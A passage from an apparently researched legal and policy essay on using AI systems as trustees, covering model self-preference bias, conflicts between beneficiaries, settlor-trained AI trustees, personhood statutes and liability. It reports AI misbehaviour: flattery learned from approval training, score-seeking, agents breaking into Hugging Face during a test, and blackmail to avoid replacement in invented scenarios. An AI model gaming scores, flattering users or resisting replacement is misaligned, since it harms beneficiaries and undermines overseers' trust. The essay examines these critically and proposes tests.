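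If a bank asked an AI trustee whether to renew its contract with the AI's provider, the advice might be biased for this reason. The bias is small enough that a provider with a clearly worse product would probably still lose, but it could decide the choice between products of similar quality. The results also suggest leaving the model's name out of the system prompt as a simple precaution. Lehr and colleagues tested older models, so a bank would need to check whether the precaution works on the one it uses.

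### A shared taste for AI-written text

Models also tend to prefer text that an AI system wrote. In an experiment Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, five models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each description and one that a person had written for the same item. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

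Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, asked whether each model was favouring its own writing in particular. Since every model had judged the work of every other, he could separate several influences on y, the share of trials in which model j chose text by model i:

y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × [i = j] + e

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how attractive model i's writing is to all judges, and bⱼ is how much judge j likes AI writing in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ measures any extra preference for its own work. The last term, e, is the unexplained remainder.

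Across all three kinds of text, the models' preference for their own writing (γ) was 0.019, or about 2 percentage points, which chance could easily have produced. The experiment was large enough to almost certainly detect a preference of 5 points. The models therefore tended to favor AI writing in general, and any preference for their own was comparatively small. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public, so others can check his calculation. A more serious limitation is that the five models date from 2024 or earlier.

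Other research he reviews has mixed results. Yang and colleagues had 20 models judge answers of equal quality, and found that eight favoured their own answers while nine marked their own down. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. But Chae and colleagues' study suggests that simply labelling an answer as the judge's own changes its score, which is consistent with Lehr and colleagues' finding about names.

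Suppose an AI trustee has to choose a builder to mend the roof of the shop. One builder writes his own quotation, and another, who offers the same work at the same price, has a chatbot write hers. If the trustee has the bias toward chatbot-written text that Laurito and colleagues found, the second builder will usually win, whichever company's chatbot she used, and the daughter loses out if the first builder is better. This bias is a functional interest even though it isn't selfish, and anyone who learns of it can exploit it.

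### Seeking a good score

Developers train models by rewarding some answers and not others, which can teach models to seek whatever earns the reward. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers have optimised models for the user's immediate approval at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They point to evidence that models endorse questionable views much more readily than people do. This weakens one premise of the argument from selflessness, that an AI system has no career and therefore no reason to please anyone. A model trained on people's approval may flatter the relative who types the questions, even though its job as trustee is to protect the child.

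Numerical scores create a similar problem. Kolt cites the computer scientists Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky, who warn that too much emphasis on metrics leads to manipulation and "a myopic focus on short-term goals". In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly driven to learn how the test was scored.

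An AI trustee judged on quarterly returns could do serious harm without breaking into anything. Suppose that a steady fund earns 1% every quarter, and that the bank scores its AI trustee by how often it beats that fund. The trustee could follow a risky strategy that earns 2% in 95% of quarters and loses 40% in the other 5%. The average return is poor:

0.95 × 2% − 0.05 × 40% = −0.1% a quarter

The risky strategy nevertheless beats the steady fund in 19 quarters out of 20, so it gets a much better score. The chance that it beats the fund in all four quarters of its first year is 81% (0.95⁴). But the daughter will not turn 25 for another 64 quarters, and the chance of at least one 40% loss by then is 96% (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). A 40% loss at the start would cost her £80,000.

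A human manager with a quarterly bonus might choose the same strategy, and a court could treat the bonus as his personal interest. The AI trustee gets no bonus, and the bank does not want the loss. Nobody has made an unauthorised profit for the daughter to recover. She would have a better claim that the bank carelessly chose a score that rewarded the wrong thing. The bank could reduce the risk by scoring the trustee on its strategy's possible losses over sixteen years as well as its recent earnings.

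### Role-play, training artefacts and real tendencies

Sceptics can explain much of this evidence without assuming that models have interests. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that reads about an affair and a planned replacement may just be continuing the story. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) supports this reading indirectly. It reports that assigning agents a profession, religion or other personal characteristic can change how well they perform unrelated tasks.

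Lehr and colleagues considered the same explanation for their results and rejected it. They reasoned that a model playing a part to please the user would become neutral when the user asked for neutrality, but the models barely changed. They also found that models matched words such as "me" with pleasant words even when nobody had given them an identity. These checks are useful but not conclusive, because a model could respond to a request for neutrality by playing a ChatGPT that claims to be neutral. The preference also moved to an invented model as soon as someone told the system that it was that model, which looks more like playing a part than attachment to oneself.

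The role-play explanation most weakens the claim that models want to survive. If a particular kind of story produces the blackmail, the tendency lacks the stability that the definition of a functional interest requires, and it may never appear in the ordinary business of a trust. The behaviour could still be harmful, because an agent that can send real emails can carry out a threat whatever produced it, and a deployer cannot rule out a real situation that resembles the story.

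Role-play also gives more power to whoever writes the system prompt. If one line telling a model who it is can change which software it recommends, the deployer controls that preference and can be responsible for it. The role-play objection doesn't weaken the results on sponsored flights, because a model that is only playing a loyal employee of the booking site still sends the traveller to the more expensive flight.

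The objection that a tendency is an artefact of training is different, because it explains where the tendency came from without denying that it exists. A preference for AI-written text is probably an artefact, but if it persists across many models and kinds of text, it still meets the definition of a functional interest, and the builder who writes his own quotation still loses the work because of it.

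Kolt's word "limited" is therefore still fair for self-preservation, where the best evidence comes from invented situations and older models. It is now too weak for score-seeking, because the break-in at Hugging Face harmed a real company. He was also right that users should not expect loyalty by default, and the experiments on sponsored flights have since quantified that concern.

A better test for trusts would use ordinary paperwork instead of affairs and shutdown warnings. Researchers could give an AI trustee a year of documents that included, among the leases and school fees, an offer from a cheaper provider to replace it. They could then repeat the test with an offer to replace a different supplier, and compare how the system described the costs and benefits of switching. If it consistently described its own replacement less favorably, the difference would be hard to dismiss as a response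 to a dramatic story.

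## One AI trustee, two beneficiaries

Suppose an AI system passed that test and every other one. It has no functional interest of its own, its provider and deployer earn nothing from the trusts it manages, and nobody has given it a hidden instruction. It can still face a conflict of duties, because it may owe loyalty to two people who want different things. This often happens within a single trust, when the settlor leaves the income to one person for life and the capital to another afterwards. Bonds that pay high interest suit the first person, while shares that grow suit the second. The duty of impartiality requires the trustee to be fair to both.

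### How judges apply the duty

William Nestle died in 1922 and left about £50,000 on trust, with a bank as trustee. His widow received a fixed yearly sum, his sons George and John received income for life, and the capital was to go to his grandchildren. His only grandchild, Georgina, received the remaining £269,203 in 1986. She sued the bank, arguing that proper management would have produced well over £1 million.

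Georgina lost in *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), although the Court of Appeal thought poorly of the bank. The bank had misunderstood its investment powers for decades and had never asked a lawyer about them. Staughton LJ found that between 1922 and 1959 it had changed the trust's investments only once without being forced to by events. But Georgina had to prove that these failings had cost the trust money, and the judges held that she had not.

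She also complained that the bank had favoured her uncle and father. Both men lived abroad and could receive the interest on certain British government bonds free of UK income tax, so they pressed the bank to sell shares and buy those bonds. According to Dillon LJ, John "bullied the Bank continually" after deciding to move to Cyprus. The bank resisted some of his demands and gave way to others. Nothing in the judgments suggests that it gained by favouring either generation.

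The trial judge, Hoffmann J, said that a trustee must act "fairly", and preferred that word to the traditional image of holding the scales equally. Staughton LJ saw no significant difference between acting fairly and acting impartially, but he allowed a trustee to favour one side. For example, a trustee may favour the person receiving the income if that person is very poor and the person waiting for the capital is rich, though it should first check the facts. The bank never found out how rich John was. He died with £330,000 of investments in Guernsey and about £250,000 in England, before debts.

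Family ties can matter too. Staughton LJ thought the bank could favour George's income because Georgina would have received nothing from George's share if he had left a child. The bank also had to consider tax, but the judge thought this would rarely justify more than a modest preference for income. In this case the tax rules also helped Georgina. The government bonds were exempt from tax on John's death, so £123,700 of them left her as much as £259,953 of taxable investments would have.

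The bank's policy was to hold half the money in shares and half in bonds. Shares averaged about 45% after 1960 and once fell to 36%. Staughton LJ would have expected more in shares if the whole family had paid UK tax, but he did not find the policy unfair. Leggatt LJ observed that any attempt to balance the two interests leaves each side able to complain.

The problem in *Lloyds Bank plc v Duker*, the case about shares in a hotel company, was easier because each person was entitled to a fixed fraction of the shares. Wilde (2023) explains in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* that an adult with a fixed portion of a trust's shares can normally demand them. In the earlier case *Re Marshall*, the Court of Appeal allowed this despite some possible harm to the other beneficiaries, after asking about the company's capital and how many shareholders it had. Judges refuse only in "special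 circumstances", which they have avoided defining. The judge in *Duker* refused because trustees must hold "an even hand" among beneficiaries.

The hotel was worth about £3 million, according to Brown. Suppose the trust's shares were together worth that much, and a minority holding would sell for 30% less than its proportion of the whole. Handing over 46/80 of the shares would have given one man £1,725,000 and left the other five people with £892,500. Selling all the shares together and dividing the money would have given the five £1,275,000. The judge did not have to decide how much anyone deserved because the fractions were already fixed, whereas a will that leaves income to a widow and capital to a son contains no fractions.

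### Bonds or shares

Suppose a man leaves £1,000,000 on trust. His widow will receive the income for 20 years, and then his son will receive the capital. The trustee can buy bonds that pay £50,000 a year and do not grow in value, or shares that pay £20,000 in the first year, with dividends and share value both growing by 4% a year.

With bonds, the widow receives £50,000 a year, or £1,000,000 in total, and the son receives the original £1,000,000. With shares, the totals are:

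widow: £20,000 × (1.04²⁰ − 1) / 0.04 ≈ £596,000

son: £1,000,000 × 1.04²⁰ ≈ £2,190,000

These totals count a pound in 20 years the same as a pound today. But a person who has the money now can invest it, so economists discount later payments. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a pound in 20 years is worth about 38p now.

| | Widow's total | Son's total | Widow's value today | Son's value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
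| Bonds | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £623,000 | £377,000 |
| Shares | £596,000 | £2,190,000 | £348,000 | £826,000 |

Shares produce more overall because they return 6% a year in dividends and growth combined. They can also fall in value, and part of their higher return compensates for that risk, which this example leaves out.

A programmer could tell the AI trustee to choose the investment with the highest score on this formula:

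score = w × (widow's value) + (1 − w) × (son's value)

The weight on the widow's interest is w, and the weight on her son's is 1 − w. Changing from shares to bonds gains her £275,000 and costs him £449,000, so bonds are the better choice only if 275w is greater than 449(1 − w), which means w must be more than about 0.62.

A loyal trustee gives its own interest a weight of zero, but that does not determine w, which divides the remaining weight between the widow and the son. If w were 0.5, the trustee would buy shares, and the widow would be £275,000 worse off than with bonds. This apparently neutral choice treats a pound as equally important whoever receives it, even if she needs it for heating and he would spend it on a second car.

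The discount rate also affects the decision. Without discounting, the trustee would buy bonds only if w exceeded about 0.75, while at a rate of 8%, w would need to exceed only 0.53. If w were 0.6, the choice between these two rates would determine whether the trustee bought bonds.

The formula also leads to extremes. At a weight of 0.61 the trustee puts everything into shares, and at 0.63 it puts everything into bonds. An even split, the policy that the judges accepted in *Nestle*, never scores better than both extremes. Yet many people would consider it a fair compromise, with the widow's value at £486,000 and the son's at £601,000. A different formula could favour compromise, but somebody would have to choose it too.

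### Separating the investment from the split

The trustee faces this choice only because the widow receives whatever the investments pay out. Many American states give trustees a power to adjust, which lets them invest for the best overall return and then move money between income and capital to treat both beneficiaries fairly. In the example, the shares pay £20,000 in the first year and rise in value by £40,000. The trustee could sell £30,000 of shares and pay the widow £50,000, as much as she would have received from bonds.

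A total-return payout reaches a similar result by a fixed rule. Each year the widow receives a set percentage of the trust's value, whether the money comes from dividends or from selling shares. The table shows what this is worth today if the trustee buys only shares.

| Yearly payout | Widow's value today | Son's value today |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £479,000 | £681,000 |
| 4% | £587,000 | £560,000 |
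| 5% | £675,000 | £460,000 |

A payout of 5% makes both the widow and the son better off than with bonds. They no longer need to argue about what to buy, because both benefit from a higher return. An AI trustee could manage this well, since finding good investments at an acceptable risk does not require it to take sides.

But the widow and son can still disagree about the payout. Raising it from 3% to 5% gains her £196,000 and costs him £221,000. If w is 0.5, the weighted formula gives its best score to a payout of zero, because money left in the trust earns 6% while the formula discounts it at 5%. The value of the son's interest would rise to £1,209,000, and the widow would receive nothing for 20 years. A court would not call that fair to her, because her husband left her the income.

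### Who may choose the split

The settlor has the best claim to decide how to balance the beneficiaries' interests, since it was his money. He could fix the payout at 4% in his will. If he wrote only that his wife's comfort should come first, someone would have to turn that phrase into a number. A programmer who decided that "first" meant a weight of 0.7 would be deciding for every family whose will used similar words.

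A statute could set a payout rate for wills that don't specify one. People could find out the rate in advance, and elected politicians would answer for it. But the rate would be the same regardless of whether a widow or her son was poorer.

The widow and son could also settle the matter themselves. As Wilde explains, adult beneficiaries of sound mind who together own the whole benefit of a trust can change its terms or end it if they all agree. A court can agree on behalf of a child under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958. An agreement would be better than anyone else's guess about what was fair, but either the widow or the son could refuse.

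A court could decide if they could not agree, but the hearings could be long. The trial in *Nestle* included seven days of oral evidence, and the appeal lasted another eight days. The judges decided whether Georgina had proved that the bank had breached its duty and caused a loss, not what the best division between shares and bonds would have been. English law therefore leaves much of the choice to the trustee, within any limits the will sets.

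The programmer has the weakest claim to choose the weight, because they don't own the money, haven't met the family and don't answer to voters. But if nobody else chooses one, the system will use the program's default. If a bank is the legal trustee and installs the system without asking about the default, it has left its own decision to the programmer. The bank would be at fault even if the default were reasonable, because it never considered this widow and this son.

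### Is the judgment beyond AI?

Brown uses *Nestle* to argue that an AI might "optimise returns numerically" but cannot appreciate the requirement of fairness, which he says takes human insight. The trustee of the widow and son's trust must work out what each option is worth to each of them, find out the facts about their lives, and decide how much those facts should count.

A program can do the calculations. The payout of zero shows that Brown's worry about optimisation is justified for a program that only calculates. But a language model could also read Staughton LJ's judgment and ask the widow about her pension and the son about his savings, though researchers would have to test how reliably it did this.

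The case also gives little reason to prefer human trustees. The bank misread a clause in the will and rarely reviewed its investments, and software could help a trustee avoid both failures. Experienced judges also disagreed about the bank's conduct. Hoffmann J thought that it had acted "conscientiously, fairly and carefully", and Staughton LJ said he could not agree. If human insight can produce both opinions from the same record, Brown cannot show that an AI lacks that insight just by pointing to an answer that some lawyers would reject.

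John's bullying suggests a more useful test. Researchers could give an AI trustee the same file several times, each time with an angrier letter from the beneficiary but no new facts. The payout should stay the same. If they then added that the beneficiary had lost a pension, the payout should probably rise. A model that had learned to please people might give way to the angry letters, as the bank sometimes did.

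Passing that test would answer Brown's claim about ability, at least for the model tested, but it would not give the model the authority to choose a weight that the settlor had left open. Brown's argument would be stronger if it rested on authority, because more capable models would not weaken it.

### Both sides of a sale

A settlor who leaves income to his widow and capital to his son under one trustee has accepted the conflict between their interests, and the trustee's task is to be fair to both. But when one AI system manages two separate trusts and one trust sells property to the other, neither settlor has agreed that the trustee should balance his beneficiary's interests against a stranger's.

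Suppose the system manages the niece's trust, which owns the shop, and the nephew's trust, which wants to buy it. The niece's trust should accept no less than £230,000, and the nephew's should pay no more than £260,000. A system that knows both limits can propose any price in between, but every price divides the £30,000 difference between the two children. A price of £245,000 would split it evenly, but each child is entitled to a trustee who tries to get them a better price.

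In *Moody v Cox and Hatt* (1917), two trustees sold property for £8,400, and one of them, Hatt, was also the buyer's solicitor. The buyer complained that the other trustee had not shown him a valuation below that price. The defence argued that Hatt owed the buyer less than a solicitor normally would, because as a trustee he had to get the best price for his beneficiaries. The court rejected this argument and held that Hatt owed his full duty to both the buyer and the beneficiaries.

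In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), Millett LJ said that a fiduciary may not act for two people whose interests may conflict unless both give informed consent. Even with consent, he must serve each of them in good faith, and must not deliberately favour one or serve one less fully because of his relationship with the other. If he cannot do his duty to one without failing the other, he must stop acting for at least one of them, and preferably both.

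According to Quimbee's summary of *Bristol and West Building Society v. Mothew*, the solicitor, Mothew, had his clients' consent to act for both the lender and the buyers. He carelessly failed to report the buyers' other borrowing, but he did not sacrifice one client's interests to help the other.

A bank could try to avoid the problem by running two copies of the same model, one for each trust, with separate memories and instructions. If the bank also kept the files and logs apart, the niece's copy would have no way to learn that the nephew's trust would pay £260,000, whereas two colleagues in an office might discuss it. Each copy could then bargain as hard as its instructions allowed.

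Separate memories would not satisfy the rule without consent, because the bank would still owe loyalty to both children. In *Bolkiah v KPMG*, a 1998 House of Lords case, Lord Millett said that one partner in a professional firm may not act for a client while another partner acts for someone with the opposite interest, unless both clients consent. Keeping each client's information secret does not cure this, because the objection is to the firm acting for both sides. Two copies of a model under one bank's control are hard to distinguish from two partners in one firm.

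Separating the copies can also keep useful information from a client. The Estates Gazette reported a case in which solicitors acted for both a lender and a man buying a flat for £220,000. They learned of two recent sales of the flat that cast doubt on its valuation but did not tell the lender, and the court held them liable for negligence. If two copies of a bank's AI had divided that work, the lender's copy might never have learned of the sales. Mothew's silence was an oversight, but a bank that designed its system to keep one copy ignorant could not claim that excuse. It would have to explain the arrangement to both clients before they agreed to it.

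The two copies would also share the model's errors. Suppose the shop is worth £240,000 but the model tends to value shops 5% too low. Both copies would consider £228,000 a good price, so the niece would lose £12,000 without either copy noticing. Two human valuers can both be mistaken, but they are less likely to make the same mistake.

If the trust deeds or a court allow it, using separate copies of the AI could be a sensible way to save money on a routine sale. Otherwise the bank should appoint an outside agent to act for one side. It could also auction the shop so that other buyers help set the price, though the nephew's trust would still need someone independent to decide its highest bid.

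Conflicts between trusts can also arise without a sale, when there is too little of an investment to go around. A system that manages thousands of trusts may seek £4 million of an attractive new bond for them but be able to buy only £1 million. Giving each trust a quarter of the amount sought for it is simple and fair, provided that the bank fixes the rule before anyone knows which trusts will benefit.

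The niece and the nephew might instead have trustees at two unrelated banks that both use the same model. Each bank would then owe loyalty to only one of them, so the rule in *Mothew* would not bar the sale. The model could still undervalue the shop for both sides, and the niece's bank would need a valuation from someone who did not use the model.

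## An AI trained to decide as the trust's founder would

A settlor may write that his wife's comfort should come first, but after he dies he can't explain how much comfort he meant. Steve Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the American law firm McGuireWoods, have suggested that he could leave behind an AI system to answer such questions for him. According to the firm, they described the idea in the May 2025 issue of *Trusts & Estates* and called the system a settlor-trained AI trustee.

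The settlor would train the system on his emails, text messages, journals and social media posts, and on his answers to questions about imaginary situations. Murphy argues in a 2025 episode of his podcast, *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, that the more of this material the system has, the more accurately it will copy the settlor's thinking.

Murphy and Hirsch leave open how much power the system should have. In the most cautious version, it only advises a human trustee, as a "living letter of wishes". An ordinary letter of wishes is a non-binding note in which a settlor tells the trustees how he hopes they will use their discretion. The system could also share decisions with human co-trustees, or serve as a protector or as a trust director, who can instruct the trustee on certain matters. In the most radical version, it makes most decisions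 with very little human oversight.

Murphy uses the Buck Trust to show why a settlor might want this. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help the needy in one California county. After her death the trust's value rose sharply, and the trustees considered helping people in other counties too. A court had to work out what Buck would have wanted in a situation she had not foreseen. Murphy asks what would have happened if the trustees could have called her.

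A trained system could have answered the questions about Buck's trust in seconds, for far less money than a lawsuit. But it would have been trained on letters Buck wrote when her fortune was much smaller, so its answer would have been a guess. The proposal is most attractive when something unexpected happens, and the training material is least likely to help then.

A settlor could test the system while he was alive. He could answer 100 new questions, keep the answers out of the training material and count how often the system agreed with him. He should answer the same questions again a month later. If he contradicted himself on 15 of them, a system that matched him 85 times would agree with him as often as he agreed with himself. Nobody could repeat the test after his death, when circumstances might have changed as much as Buck's did.

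### The father's friend

Suppose the father who left the shop and £200,000 to his daughter had trained such a system to run the trust. His oldest friend owned a restaurant. The father lent him money several times, and his emails show that he never regretted it, even when the friend repaid him late. Ten years after the father's death, the restaurant is failing and the friend asks the trust to lend him £80,000. The system correctly predicts that the father would have agreed, and makes the loan. The restaurant closes and the trust loses the money.

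The system owns nothing and gains nothing, but it learned to favour the father's friends. It therefore has a functional interest, which its designers gave it on purpose. The father could be as generous as he liked with his own money, but a trustee must use the daughter's money for the daughter.

The training material could also produce favouritism that the father never intended. People write long emails to colleagues and to relatives they are arguing with, and hardly any to a nine-year-old who lives in the same house. If the father quarrelled with his sister by email in his last year, the system might become biased against every request she made on the child's behalf.

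Supporters of the proposal can reply that trustees are supposed to follow the settlor's intent. *That's Not What Mom or Dad Wanted*, an article for estate planners, reports that courts have for centuries described carrying out that intent as their main purpose in trust cases, although many settlors never explain what they intend. The father owned the money and set the terms on which his daughter would receive it, whereas the aunt's employer was an outsider who wanted a cheap lease. A system that helped the trustee understand the father's terms would make the trustee more loyal.

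This is a good answer for the decisions that the father made when he created the trust. He chose his daughter as the beneficiary and 25 as the age at which she would receive everything. He could also have used the deed to let the trustee lend money to his friend. But a settlor who creates a trust for other people "relinquishes dominion and control" over the property, as Cooper (2008) puts it in *Empty Promises*. The loan to the restaurant was a new decision, which the system made for him ten years after he had given up the right to make it.

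A trustee may still ask what the father would have wanted, but the father controls the trust after his death if the trustee is not free to disagree with the answer. Suppose the system recommends the loan, but the aunt wants to refuse because her niece needs the money for university. If she can refuse, she has used the system like a letter of wishes that can also answer questions. Her niece's needs count only as much as the father would have let them count if the aunt has to obey.

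The difference grows with time. If the father had lived, he might have fallen out with his friend or come to respect a career he once laughed at. The system will keep applying the opinions he held when he trained it unless someone updates it, and whoever updates it gains influence over the trust. Joseph Pulitzer, another of Murphy's examples, wanted his family to keep his newspaper, *The World*, for higher motives than profit, but it began losing money after his death. A system trained on his letters might have directed the trustees to keep publishing until the money ran out.

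Murphy himself asks whether such control could stifle the independence of later generations. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* raises the same worry about family businesses, where one generation has always had to stop deciding so that the next could learn to decide. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries towards doing what settlors want. She is writing mainly about trusts for pets, AI companions and other purposes, but family trusts would move in the same direction if trustees had to obey an AI trained to decide as the founder would.

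American tax law makes a similar distinction. *A Review of Grantor Trusts* (Impert, 2014) explains that if a settlor keeps the power to add beneficiaries, the trust property counts as part of his taxable estate. He can avoid this by giving the power to someone else, but if he chooses someone such as an employee, the tax authorities could argue that he still controls it. They could argue the same about software built to imitate him. Murphy warns of this risk, and also that too much control could defeat the trust's protection against creditors.

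### Why software cannot be the trustee

Murphy thinks an AI system cannot legally serve as trustee at present. In most American states, only individuals and certain organisations, such as banks and trust companies, can be trustees. Someone has to own the shop, appear as the defendant if the daughter sues, and have money to pay her if she wins. Software can do none of these things because the law does not recognise it as a person.

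*Robo-Executor*, by the law firm Hull & Hull, reaches the same conclusion about Ontario, where the word "person" in a statute normally covers human beings and corporations but not AI systems. An estate trustee, who administers a dead person's property, may need to swear an affidavit, take on liability and testify under oath, and an AI system can do none of these. *Robo-Executor* adds that the job takes empathy and cultural awareness. That argument is weaker, because a trust company has no empathy either. A trust company can be a trustee because it has legal status, its own money and staff who can give evidence.

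Some American states have passed laws to stop courts from recognising AI systems as persons. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Tennessee's bill became law in April 2026, the legislative tracker FastDemocracy shows, although the Regulatory Review article, published that June, lists it as pending. The word "person" in Tennessee's statutes now excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines of any kind. Folha de Pernambuco's *Casamento com inteligência artificial entra na mira de parlamentares republicanos nos EUA* reports that *Wired* also counted four states with such laws, and 23 bills since 2022.

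Other bills have not gone that far. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. Ohio's bill had its third committee hearing in November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists no later hearing.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would affect trusts more than Tennessee's law does. It would bar an AI system from owning property, bearing liability or serving as a director or manager of a company. The Missouri House of Representatives has considered a bill with similar bans on ownership and management. These measures change little for an AI trustee for now, because courts do not treat software as a person anyway, but they make it harder for a judge to start doing so.

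### A company with a human manager

Murphy and Hirsch would avoid this problem by using a limited liability company (LLC). The company would be the trustee, since it is a legal person and can own the shop and go to court. A human would manage the company, and its operating agreement, which sets its internal rules, could require the manager to follow the AI system's directions.

Murphy calls the manager "a human in the loop" who protects the trust against the system's errors, but a manager who has to follow directions gives little protection. If the agreement lets him refuse the loan to the restaurant, he makes the decision, and his own friends, money and career could give him a conflict of interest. If it does not, he cannot stop the trust from lending the £80,000. The agreement could let him refuse only when the system has made a factual mistake, such as inventing an email. That would be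 a useful check, but it would not have stopped the loan, because the system was right about the father.

The Ohio bill might rule out the arrangement. It would void any appointment of an AI system as a manager or to a "similar role" in a company. A court could decide that a system has such a role if the manager must follow its directions, whatever the operating agreement calls the system.

### Who pays for the lost £80,000

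When the daughter turns 25, she finds out about the loan and wants the money back. She can sue the company, because it was the trustee and owed her loyalty. The operating agreement is no defence, since she was not a party to it. But the company may own nothing except £2,000, and its owners do not normally have to pay its debts.

The manager probably has more money, but she would find it harder to win against him. He owed his duties mainly to the company, and he did what its agreement required. She would have a better case if he had known the restaurant was about to close and had said nothing.

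Her father did much of what a deployer does, because he chose the training material and gave the system its instructions. But he is dead, and his executors will have paid out his estate long ago. If a trust company ran the system for a fee, she could try to sue the company as the deployer.

The provider could answer that its product worked as intended, because it accurately predicted what her father would do. The Ohio bill would make a developer liable for harm caused by a defect in the system's design or in the instructions for using it, but it's hard to call an accurate prediction a defect. She might argue that the provider should have warned buyers that a system trained to decide as a settlor would is not necessarily loyal to the beneficiary.

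If the Ohio bill became law, it would help her more against the company and its manager. It would make the owner or user who directed the AI system responsible for the harm, and it defines "owner" to include anyone who controls or operates the system. It would also let her pursue the people behind the company if she could prove that they had deliberately underfunded it to avoid paying damages. The bill's purpose is to deny AI systems legal personhood, but its rules on who pays would matter more to her.

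William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can already hold deployers responsible. In his view, an AI system can create a fiduciary relationship by the way it presents itself and the trust it encourages, and the deployer then owes the resulting duties. Courts would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, what the system told users about itself and how far they relied on it. This resembles the courts' reasoning about the solicitor in *Boardman*. The deployer would owe duties only for what its system undertook to do, and could not escape them through standard terms of service.

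The duty of loyalty that Marks describes would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of users' emotional reliance. The ban on exploiting emotional reliance matters if the system talks to the daughter the way her dead father did. She might accept a refusal or a suggested purchase from it that she would have questioned from a bank.

Marks's argument works less well for a child who has never used the system. He bases the deployer's duty on the user's trust, and the nine-year-old daughter may not know the system exists. A court could extend his reasoning by asking whose property the deployer agreed to manage, which is closer to how trust law protects a child who has never met her trustee.

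### Deeds that excuse the trustee

The settlor can make the daughter's claim much harder through the trust deed. Matthew Erskine, an American estate lawyer, describes how in *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (2026). American states compete for trust business, and some have let settlors remove protections that beneficiaries used to have. Forty-seven states allow directed trusts, in which a trust director controls some decisions and the trustee carries them out. In many of those states, the director need not be a fiduciary, and the trustee is not liable for following the director's instructions. Delaware also allows exculpation clauses, which excuse a trustee in advance for everything short of wilful misconduct. Erskine reads this as covering even gross negligence and recklessness.

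Erskine imagines a trust that uses all of these rules and is also kept secret from the beneficiaries. The director lets an AI system move the investments around without checking its decisions, and the beneficiaries lose money. The director owed them no fiduciary duty, the deed excuses the trustee, and the AI system is only a tool. The beneficiaries do not know they have anything to complain about. Erskine says several jurisdictions would allow this.

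Erskine gives no example of a real trust in which it has happened, and not every state's law would permit it. The D.C. Council (2023) considered a bill based on a model law for directed trusts. According to the explanation that came with the bill, someone would always keep "ultimate responsibility" for each part of the administration. Under that approach, the settlor can move a duty from the trustee to the director but cannot eliminate it. Erskine's warning therefore applies to states with weaker rules and settlors who choose them.

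A system trained by the settlor could lead to the same result without anyone having bad intentions. The father trains the system and writes the deed. He might sensibly think that nobody would manage the company if following the system could bankrupt them, and so excuse the manager from liability. The manager would then have less reason to check what the system does. Erskine points to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when it is wrong, and expects it to get worse when nobody is liable for carelessness. Marks's objection to standard terms of service would not obviously help the daughter, because her father, not the deployer, wrote the exculpation clause.

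### Insurance, bonds and reserves

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, argues that a duty to put the client first has "no teeth" without personal liability, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*. A human adviser who breaks that duty can face lawsuits and regulatory penalties, but an AI system cannot suffer in the same way.

Lo is right about the system, but a penalty can still work if it falls on someone who can change it. In the Schwab case, the companies behind the robo-adviser paid, which gave them a reason to behave differently. Penalties are harder to use with a settlor-trained system, because the person who chose its preferences is dead and the company that carries them out may have no money.

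To make sure that beneficiaries get paid, the company could be required to carry insurance, post a bond or keep a reserve for claims. Brown recommends insurance and indemnity funds to trustees who use AI, but would also keep them liable. With a bond, a third party promises to pay the beneficiary up to a fixed amount if the trustee commits a breach. The issuer normally expects the trustee to repay it, so it would probably refuse to cover a company with no assets unless somebody with money guaranteed repayment.

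Insuring against breaches by AI trustees looks manageable if the losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 trusts use AI trustees and each has a 1% chance every year of losing £80,000 through a breach. The expected cost is £800 a year for each trust, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer should expect about 10 claims a year, and £1.6 million would cover every claim in more than 99.8% of years.

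But the losses may not be independent. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, points out that many AI entities can run on the same model, so that one defect harms people across all of them at once (abstract reproduced in Solum's 2026 post, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). In an extreme case, all 1,000 trusts lose £80,000 in the same year, once a century. The average yearly cost is still £800 for each trust, but in the bad year the claims total £80 million, and a fund of £1.6 million would cover 2% of them.

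Zucca also warns that owners can weaken reserve requirements by splitting their business among many small companies, because creating another AI entity costs almost nothing. Suppose the law requires a reserve of 5% of the property under management. One company that manages 100 trusts of £200,000 each must keep £1 million, which would easily cover the daughter's £80,000. If the owner sets up a separate company for each trust, the reserves still add up to £1 million, but her trustee has only £10,000 of it, so she would lose the other £70,000.

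Making the AI a legal person would not solve this. Zucca treats AI personhood as another grant of limited liability, so an AI trustee with its own small fund could leave the daughter as badly off as a company with no assets would. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose legal personhood for AI systems more broadly and recommend keeping natural persons in control of them.

The law could instead place liability on someone with enough money to pay. Britain did this for self-driving cars with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which, according to Brown, shifts responsibility for accidents in self-driving mode from the driver to insurers, software developers and manufacturers. A similar law for trusts could make the deployer liable for breaches and require the provider to pay into a single fund for all the trusts that use its model, however many companies hold them. One reason for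 the provider to contribute is that, according to Zucca's abstract, under current rules it bears only a small part of the harm its defects cause.

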